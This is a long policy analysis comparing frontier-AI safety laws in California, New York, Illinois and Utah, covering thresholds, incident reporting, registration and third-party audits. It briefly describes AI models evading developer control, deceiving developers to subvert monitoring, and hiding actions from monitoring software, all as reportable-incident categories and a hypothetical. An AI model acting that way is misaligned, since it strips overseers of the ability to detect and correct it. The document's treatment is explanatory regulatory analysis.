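SB 53 is less clear when two companies share the training. It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use more than the threshold amount of compute on it. A start-up that lightly adjusts another company's frontier model is therefore probably not a frontier developer, which seems to be the intention. But if one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, the finished model is over the threshold, yet on the natural reading neither company has used enough compute to count.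 SB 1047's separate fine-tuning test wouldn't have caught this case either, because it applied only to models built on one that was already covered.

Most of the law's demanding duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Because the test counts revenue and not investment, a laboratory that had sold nothing could raise billions of dollars, train a model as capable as any on the market, and still avoid those duties, whereas Biden's order would have required it to report in full.

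SB 53's definition of a developer includes companies that have only started training a model, but the law does not require them to tell the state that training has begun or to report their plans or computing clusters.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk." It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

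- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

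SB 53's wording on cyberattacks is narrow. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack may not qualify, because humans are overseeing the model throughout. The July version of the bill would have included this attack, since it covered models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack." It also counted harm from a whole "scheme, or course of conduct," whereas under the signed law a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would not add up to a catastrophe. These choices also matter outside California because New York later copied some of SB 53's definitions.

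### The published documents

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, and follow it. The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous, the precautions it takes when a model reaches them, the security of unreleased model weights, and its use of outside evaluators. The company must also describe how it manages risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

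SB 53 lets each company decide where the danger thresholds should be and how good its precautions must be, but makes it illegal to break those rules once they are published. The attorney general can then enforce them without any state official having to decide what safe AI development looks like. This also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" is hard to break. The July version of the bill would have required auditors to report any part of a protocol too unclear to check, but the signed law gives nobody that job. A company can also weaken its commitments if it publishes a justification.

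Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, by the time it deploys the model. The basic report mostly describes the product: the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on those uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework.

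Many developers already release a "system card" or "model card" that describes a model and its safety tests, and the law lets them put the required information there. Developers must publish this information when they make a model available to third parties for something other than development or evaluation. A model that stays inside the company does not need a transparency report, whereas Biden's order also covered unreleased models.

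### Reports to the Office of Emergency Services

SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The office coordinates the state's response to disasters and houses its cybersecurity center. Developers must send the summaries every three months, the same interval as in the federal draft rule, unless they inform the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule."

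California receives only a company's summary of its own assessment, much less than the plans, security details and test results that the Commerce Department had asked for. The state's Office of Emergency Services must let only staff with a specific need to know see the summary.

All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office. The law recognizes four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
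- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office has to review only those from developers.

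Three of the four categories of reportable incident apply only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has caused harm. If foreign spies copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53, even though it could have serious consequences a year later. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours. Only the deception category can provide early warning, and it depends on the developer noticing the deception and judging that it raised the risk of catastrophe.

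From January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymized and combined. The office and the attorney general may also pass individual incident reports to the federal government, but they do not have to.

### Protection for employees

A frontier developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the list does not include journalists. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter.

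If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. If the employee wins, the court can make the employer pay their legal fees.

The weakness of the whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The July version had included contractors, unpaid advisers and board members. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. The working group had warned that such protection can miss dangerous but legal conduct.

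### Penalties, redactions and secrecy

The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and trivial for the largest developers. The attorney general cannot use SB 53 to stop a release.

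SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but SB 53 itself sets no fine if they don't. It preserves remedies under existing laws, so the attorney general might be able to act against them under those.

The state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year for enforcement, and said it could not do the work without extra funding, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The estimate seems to be for an earlier draft, under which the department would have received the incident reports itself.

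Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see unredacted safety protocols on request. SB 53 has no such clause, so an official who doubts a redaction would have to use other investigative powers.

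Californians can normally request documents from state agencies under the Public Records Act, but the legislature exempted incident reports, assessments of internal use, and reports from covered employees. The public therefore sees the frameworks and transparency reports, while the most sensitive information goes to a few officials, as it would have under Biden's order.

### A federal standard can replace part of the law

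SB 53 lets developers follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead of California's if the state's Office of Emergency Services designates one. The standard can be a federal law, regulation or guidance document, but it must be meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its incident reporting requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard no longer has to report incidents to California, but breaking that standard becomes a violation of California law, even if the standard is voluntary federal guidance.

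The clause covers only incident reports. Developers would still have to publish frameworks and transparency reports and send the state their summaries of internal risk. The office must adopt a regulation before the clause can take effect, and must revoke it if the federal standard no longer qualifies. Congress can displace the rest of SB 53 through ordinary pre-emption, and the law itself provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

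### The arguments at passage

Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill. In a letter reproduced by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the Secure AI Project argued that developers themselves warn of serious risks but had no legal duty to tell the public how they manage them. It stressed that the requirements were minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. That helped the bill politically, but the law still adds a legal obligation. After the 2024 veto, Wiener had said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public." A company could previously drop its published safety policy without notice, whereas SB 53 requires it to keep one, follow it, and explain any material change.

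The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Business Software Alliance and several other trade groups opposed the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, raised the most detailed objections in the Senate analysis. It called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and worried that companies could be investigated for what a model might do rather than what it had done. It also warned that publishing safety details would help competitors and attackers, and that the paperwork would burden start-ups and drive AI development out of the state.

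Parts of that letter addressed earlier drafts. It criticized a $100 million compute-cost threshold that is not in the signed law, and the burden on start-ups largely disappeared once the main duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The right to redact addresses much of the concern about attackers. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because the law never explains what it means for a model to evade control. But the penalties are for failing to publish, failing to report, misleading the public, or breaking one's own framework, so a developer does not violate SB 53 merely because its model poses a catastrophic risk.

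The leading developers were less united than the trade groups. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few days before the Assembly vote. The committee had taken the bill's $100 million revenue test from a transparency proposal that Anthropic published in July. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August, urging him to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. The legislature granted only a small part of this. The federal alternative in SB 53 covers only incident reporting, and a company's agreement with an agency would not qualify because the office can designate only laws, regulations and guidance documents.

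## New York's RAISE Act: registration, faster incident reports and a supervising office

New York's legislature passed its own bill for frontier developers, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version resembled SB 1047, the California bill Newsom had vetoed, more than it resembled SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators amend it, and the amendment she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced nearly all of it with text adapted from SB 53. New York kept a much shorter deadline for incident reports than SB 53 sets, and added a register of large developers and an office that can write rules. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

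### What the bill lost before the first vote

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill in March 2025. That first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), was closer to Biden's order than any later one. It would have required a company planning to train its first very large model to write a safety protocol, publish it and send it to the state attorney general before training began. The attorney general would therefore have learned of a newcomer's plans in advance, as the Commerce Department would have under the order, but would not have received advance notice of an established developer's next model.

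The bill would also have required large developers to report each year what they had spent on computing power to train their frontier models, and to hire an outside auditor annually and publish the auditor's report. It would have protected employees who warned of serious dangers, counting contractors and unpaid safety advisers as employees.

None of this was in the bill that the Senate passed on June 12. Open States, a site that tracks state legislation, lists two rounds of amendments, on June 3 and June 9. The bill therefore had no audit requirement when Hochul negotiated her changes six months later.

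The June version was still much stricter than SB 53. According to the text the New York State Senate published, it covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent a total of more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. These companies could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from crimes a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. They also had to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. State officials could ask to see the safety protocol with almost nothing blacked out.

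"Deploy" had an unusually broad meaning that included a developer's own use of a model, except to train, develop or evaluate frontier models or to comply with the law. A company that used an unreleased model in its accounts department would first have needed a published protocol and adequate safeguards, as it would for a public release.

The June version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing power cost more than $5 million. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can come close to the larger one's abilities with far less training compute, so it may fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations.

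Between March and June, legislators also changed the penalties. The first bill set them at up to 5 percent of what the developer had spent on computing power for its frontier models, and up to 15 percent for later violations. The June version replaced these percentages with flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which raised the limits for developers that had spent less than $200 million and lowered them for those that had spent more.

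### Hochul's condition

The bill reached Hochul on December 9, 2025, and she signed it ten days later. According to the law firm Davis Polk, her approval depended on the legislature passing changes she had already agreed with its leaders. In New York, such a change is called a chapter amendment. Hochul signed the June text as it stood, and the changes followed in a separate bill introduced on January 6.

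In *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, the governor's announcement of the signing on EIN Presswire, Hochul stressed that the law built on California's framework and gave the leading technology states "a unified benchmark." Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, said it went beyond SB 53 "in significant ways" and called it the strongest AI transparency law in the country. Both descriptions are defensible, but neither mentioned that the ban on unsafe deployment was being removed.

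Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a lawyers' analysis written after the signing, also missed the extent of the coming changes. It listed a revenue test, lower penalties and a new office, and still told developers to prepare the old safety protocols. The amendment repealed and replaced the whole article. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the amendment passed the second chamber on March 11, 2026, and that Hochul signed it on March 27.

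The June text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which by a simple count was March 19. The amendment moved that date to January 2027, but Hochul signed it eight days too late to stop the original from taking effect. On paper, New York seems to have had a ban on unsafe deployment for about a week.

| | Introduced March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amendment signed March 2026 |
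|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates |
| Deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Distilled models | Covered | Covered above $5 million in compute cost | Covered only if they pass 10^26 operations themselves |
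| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | The same | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | 5 percent of compute cost | $10 million | $1 million |
| Highest penalty for a later violation | 15 percent of compute cost | $30 million | $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Yes | Yes | Not provided for |

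A few changes made the act stricter. The amendment lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50, gave some duties to smaller frontier developers, who had none under the June version, and added California's requirement for regular summaries of risks from internal use.

### Three days to report an incident

The New York State Senate's final text has the same definitions of a frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as SB 53. It also copies that law's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports, so a company that has prepared these documents for California should have little to add.

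New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days from discovering it. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first.

The second trigger may matter as much as the number of hours. If an engineer found signs in the logs that a model had hidden its actions from the company's monitoring software, the company might spend two weeks working out whether the model had deceived it and whether that made a catastrophe more likely. In New York, the reporting period would probably start well before that investigation ended. The company can file an amended report later, so it has little reason to wait until it is certain.

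New York also kept California's 24-hour deadline for warning the authorities about incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), this warning does not replace the 72-hour report to the state. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

New York's final act requires faster incident reports, but it covers fewer incidents that have not yet caused harm than the June version did. Under the June version, developers would have had 72 hours to report stolen weights, a serious failure of their controls, or a model acting on its own initiative, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the final act, as in California, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone has suffered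 harm.

As in California, the attorney general can seek fines under the act only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has no counterpart to SB 53's whistleblower protections, so employees must rely on any protections in other laws.

### Registering with the state

New York's main addition is the disclosure statement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would copy the registration duty at the federal level.

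The statement must give:

- the company's name, and any other names it does business under;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
- its main owners;
- three people whom officials can contact with questions about the act.

The ownership rules depend on whether the company's shares trade publicly. A private company, or one with a private parent, must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of it, along with anyone who did in the past five years. A public company lists only those who own 50 percent or more. Few large public companies have an owner with a stake that large, so their lists will often be empty. The rule produces far more information about private laboratories, whose investors are otherwise hard to identify.

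A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model changes. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The list must leave out their contact details, but the act does not specify whether it can include their owners.

These requirements apply only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A chatbot available to New Yorkers is clearly covered, wherever the company has its headquarters, but a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only in its California offices probably isn't. Businesses that merely use or build on somebody else's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. The act also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium, and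 academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

The act doesn't let officials reject a company because its models are dangerous, even though the prohibition resembles a licensing system. The penalty for failing to register is small. After notice and a hearing, the state can charge $1,000 for each day that a company goes without filing or leaves false information uncorrected, plus any unpaid share of the costs. A full year of daily fines comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The attorney general could probably also seek a larger fine, because the act penalizes failure to transmit a required document.

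The clause that sets the daily penalty applies to anyone who operates "a large frontier model," a term the act never defines. The legislature presumably meant a large developer's frontier model, and a court would probably read it that way.

### An office that can write rules

The June version directed reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. The amendment directs them instead to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The new office is named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT.

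DIGIT reviews incident reports from developers, and every three months it receives each large developer's summary of the risks from using its own models internally. A developer needs DIGIT's agreement to follow a different schedule, whereas in California it can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing. DIGIT can also share the incident reports and summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. This would suit DIGIT's department, which supervises banks, and might spare other states from building their own channels.

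The reports are exempt from New York's public records law, but the amendment seems to contain another drafting error. The exemption refers to summaries of internal risk filed under section 1421, which deals with published documents, while the duty to file them is in section 1422. Someone seeking the summaries could argue that they are not exempt. The argument would probably fail, because the act elsewhere requires the office to keep them confidential.

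DIGIT must produce a similar annual report on incidents from January 1, 2028, a year after California's first report is due. The office can also include other information about the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the act.

Like its Californian counterpart, the office can let developers follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter, so one with a 15-day deadline would be unlikely to qualify. Developers that choose the federal standard must also send New York a copy of each report when they file it with the federal government.

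DIGIT's broadest power is in section 1429, which lets it adopt rules to implement the act and consider requiring companies to report or publish further information if that would help safety and transparency. The legislature's examples include information about what happened after an incident and copies of the companies' frameworks. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no general power of this kind. The RAISE Act does not let DIGIT set a minimum safety standard or stop a release.

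The department divides the office's running costs among large developers "in pro rata shares," but the act doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. The state budgeted $10.4 million to implement the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on Hochul's plans. If ten companies split that sum equally, each would owe about $1 million, as much as the maximum fine for a first violation. Annual bills could be lower, because some of the money is for building computer systems. The total budget is still about five times what California's Department of Justice thought it would need each year for enforcement.

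### Preparations in the fall of 2026

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026, a little over three months before the act takes effect. Gilman, the deputy director responsible for the RAISE Act, had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which sells security and compliance services. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that staff from elsewhere in the department were already working on the act and that more full-time employees would join in the following weeks and months.

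At the same event, Hochul said the state was considering additions to the law. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), one was a "kill switch" for isolating or shutting down an advanced model that was out of control. SB 1047 would have required something similar. DIGIT's power to demand information hardly extends to requiring a kill switch, so Hochul would most likely need new legislation.

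The state opened its registration portal on November 10 and told large developers to register by January 1. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that a spokesperson declined to say how the state would act against companies that didn't register. The act provides for at least the daily penalty. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that on November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law. The unit matters because the attorney general, not DIGIT, can sue a company for breaking its own framework.

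The Department of Financial Services has also issued guidance. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide written after James's announcement, summaries of internal risk will be due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. If the first period is the first quarter of 2027, the first summaries will be due by April 30. The guide relies on the statute and the department's guidance, and does not mention any regulations under section 1429.

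When the portal opened, Hochul also launched a research center at Binghamton University, part of the state university system. The center has $55 million in donations and capital and will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Expert review could be useful because neither New York nor California requires an outside audit.

Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* objected that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, and the RAISE Act will not change that for unreleased models. This is largely right, although the quarterly summaries do concern models that a company uses internally, including unreleased ones. Those summaries go to DIGIT in confidence. DIGIT could share them with other government bodies, possibly including a center at a state university, but the center would still have no model to test.

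### How much of the 2023 reporting the statement restores

Like Biden's order, the disclosure statement requires a developer to identify itself to a government even if it has done nothing wrong. The required disclosures otherwise overlap little. Both cover ownership, but the order required developers to report who owned and possessed the model weights, while New York requires them to report who owns the company. The statement does not cover training plans, computing clusters, security or red-team results.

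Registration does not reliably show that a company has begun to train a model, because a registered company can start any number of training runs before its next renewal. A first filing could reveal more. If a company with more than $500 million in revenue trained its first frontier model in a New York data center, it would need a statement on file as soon as training began, and its name would appear on the public list. But if it trained the model in another state, the duty might not arise until somebody used the model in New York, perhaps on the day of its release.

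DIGIT may be able to ask for more, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office," which, read literally, could include planned training runs. A developer would reply that the legislature listed only information about the company's identity, and that training plans are a different kind of information. Section 1429 is a better basis for such a request because it expressly mentions additional reports. Its examples include "sharing plans and protocols," but that could mean either handing over a developer's plans or describing how the developer plans to share information.

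A rule under section 1429 could require quarterly notices like those the Bureau of Industry and Security drafted in 2024, without relying on the Defense Production Act. It would cover only models with some connection to New York. It would also invite a lawsuit over whether an office that "may consider" new reporting requirements can impose them.

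## Illinois and Utah: a law that adds outside audits and a bill that failed

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, Illinois became the third state to impose reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York. Illinois legislators reused most of the text of the two earlier laws and added an annual audit by an outside firm, which legislators in California and New York had dropped. In Utah, a similar bill without audits stalled in the House of Representatives, and the White House then wrote to a legislative leader to oppose it.

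The Illinois House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 on May 27, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported. According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, which suggests that at least two of the leading developers expect audits to be tolerable.

### What Illinois took from California and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows SB 53's definitions of frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It keeps the $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers and gives them much the same duties on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk. Illinois also copied SB 53's protections for safety staff who report dangers, and amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who in good faith reports a violation of the act.

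Illinois adopted New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, its maximum fines and its disclosure statement. Developers must renew the statement every year, rather than every two years as in New York. They file it with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Incident reports go to both that agency and the attorney general.

Illinois slightly changed the definition of a frontier developer, which could matter for companies that build on someone else's model. The definition in SB 53 depends on how much computing power the company itself has used. The Illinois definition covers a company that trains a model with computing power that meets the threshold of 10^26 operations, including the original training run. This might close the gap in SB 53 that arises when two companies each do part of the training. Although the legislature probably didn't intend it,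 the change might also turn a start-up that lightly adjusts a published frontier model into a frontier developer, which would have to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report.

Registration, transparency reports and incident reports start on January 1, 2027, but companies do not need a framework or an audit until January 1, 2028. Large developers' transparency reports must summarize risk assessments made under their frameworks, so during 2027 the reports will depend on a document that Illinois does not yet require. In practice, these companies will already have written a framework for California.

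Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a single template. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. A developer could hardly avoid all three laws, but because they are so similar, it can write most of its documents once for all of them.

### Why an audit changes what a report is worth

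Under Biden's order, the Commerce Department would have had to rely on each company's own account of its security and test results. SB 53 has the same weakness. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help people make biological weapons before its staff use the model widely, then skips the test. California's attorney general will probably find out only if an employee speaks up or the company admits it. An auditor can ask for the test records and compare their dates with the date staff got access.

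Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the law a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is accurate if "verification" means checking that the company did what it said it would do.

### What the auditor must check

Each year, a large frontier developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act. That section covers the framework, the transparency reports and the summaries of internal risk, and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor's report must cover:

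- whether the developer has substantially complied with the section;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real authority to carry out the framework;
- the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest.

The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. A company that sets its danger thresholds very high and promises only weak safeguards can keep those promises and receive a clean report. The assessment of internal controls comes closest to a test of quality, but it concerns whether the company is organized to keep its promises. The auditor could still find that a framework fails to address one of the ten required subjects.

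Vague frameworks will be difficult to audit. The Illinois law does not require auditors to point out passages that are too unclear to check, a requirement included in the July 2025 version of SB 53, but an honest auditor could do so when describing its methods.

Incident reporting also falls largely outside the audit, because the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. The auditor would check whether the company followed the procedures its framework must describe for identifying and responding to incidents, but not whether it reported every incident to the state within 72 hours. The drafters may have intended the audit to cover reporting too. The act lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of parts of the act, and one condition is that the federal standard requires audits of "critical safety incident reporting" at least as demanding as the state's own.

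### What the public and the state see

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including full versions of documents that the company published with redactions. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a copy with a summary of the findings, and send another copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can redact both copies, but only on the same grounds as in California.

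The state therefore receives essentially the same report as the public, and if officials ask to see the original, the company may still apply the redactions. But the act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation or a lawsuit. Otherwise, officials must trust that the auditor, whom the company chose, properly examined the parts they cannot read.

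Illinois sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company that hires its first auditor late in 2028 might not publish a report until 2029.

### Are there enough auditors, and who pays them?

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, has argued that no credible system of independent AI auditors exists yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Supporters can point to the later start date, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) noted gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. That may be enough for compliance audits, since checking records against a company's written promises resembles work that auditors already do in other industries. It is much less likely to be enough to train people to judge whether a test for dangerous biology skills is any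 good. Illinois requires only that the auditor employ or contract with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

At a panel in Washington on December 1, 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said lawmakers should first define what an audit measures and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," a phrase borrowed from accounting that has no settled meaning for AI safety. The law does specify that auditors measure the company's compliance with its own framework and the rest of Section 10. Auditors can do this without an agreed standard of safety, but the results don't show the public whether a model is safe.

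Cost is a weaker objection here than for most regulation, because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit. The modest fines are a bigger concern. The maximum fine is $1 million at first and then triples. If a thorough audit cost more than $1 million, a company could save money in the first year by skipping it and paying the fine, though few companies would want the publicity.

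Developers also worry about exposing their secrets. Illinois lets them make the auditor read documents on their premises, sign confidentiality agreements, and accept limits on copying or even note-taking. These precautions are reasonable for model weights or a list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards. But a developer could use the same rules to make a critical audit very hard to document, and the act does not provide for anyone to settle disputes over how strict the rules should be.

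The objection I find hardest to answer on the text of the act is that companies choose and pay their own auditors.

The Illinois act bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars developers from making the audit fee depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient, and the act does not require developers to change auditors periodically or give the state a say in which auditor they choose. Publishing the lead auditor's signature and methods puts the audit firm's reputation at stake, which helps only if outsiders can tell a careful audit from a lenient one.

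### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

California instead regulated who may audit AI systems, through two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework," according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Despite the CBS headline, neither law requires developers to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains.

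Starting January 1, 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers or conducts a covered AI audit in California to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must describe their services and procedures when they register, and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

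The independence rules go further than those in Illinois. An auditor may not take on an audit if any financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The company can still pay the auditor, but the rules make it harder for a firm to approve a safety program it recently designed.

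SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are outside bodies with a government credential. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them as "super-auditors" able to assess whether a system or model goes beyond minimum compliance. They could therefore judge the quality of a developer's precautions, which the Illinois audits do not cover. Fathom sponsored the bill, AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it.

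Developers have some reason to volunteer for an audit, because it can help reduce their legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq. But companies with weak precautions have the least reason to volunteer, so a voluntary system may mostly audit companies with stronger ones.

Nine days later, Newsom signed an executive order that moved some of the deadlines up by about a year. In it, he also asked experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws and raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies. If auditors register sooner, Illinois developers could hire from California's list when their own audits begin in 2028, though Illinois does not require them to.

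### Utah's bill asked for some earlier warnings

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The version that a House committee substituted that month, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Its main duties would have fallen on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish a public safety plan much like a California framework, report safety incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and send the office summaries of internal risk every three months.

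Fiefia's bill would also have required large developers to have a child protection plan if they ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. These developers would have had to report incidents in which the chatbot behaved toward a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe emotional distress if a human did it.

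Although the 15-day deadline was slower than the one in Illinois, the list of incidents was broader in ways that matter for early warning:

| | Illinois act | Utah HB 286, January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Always reportable |
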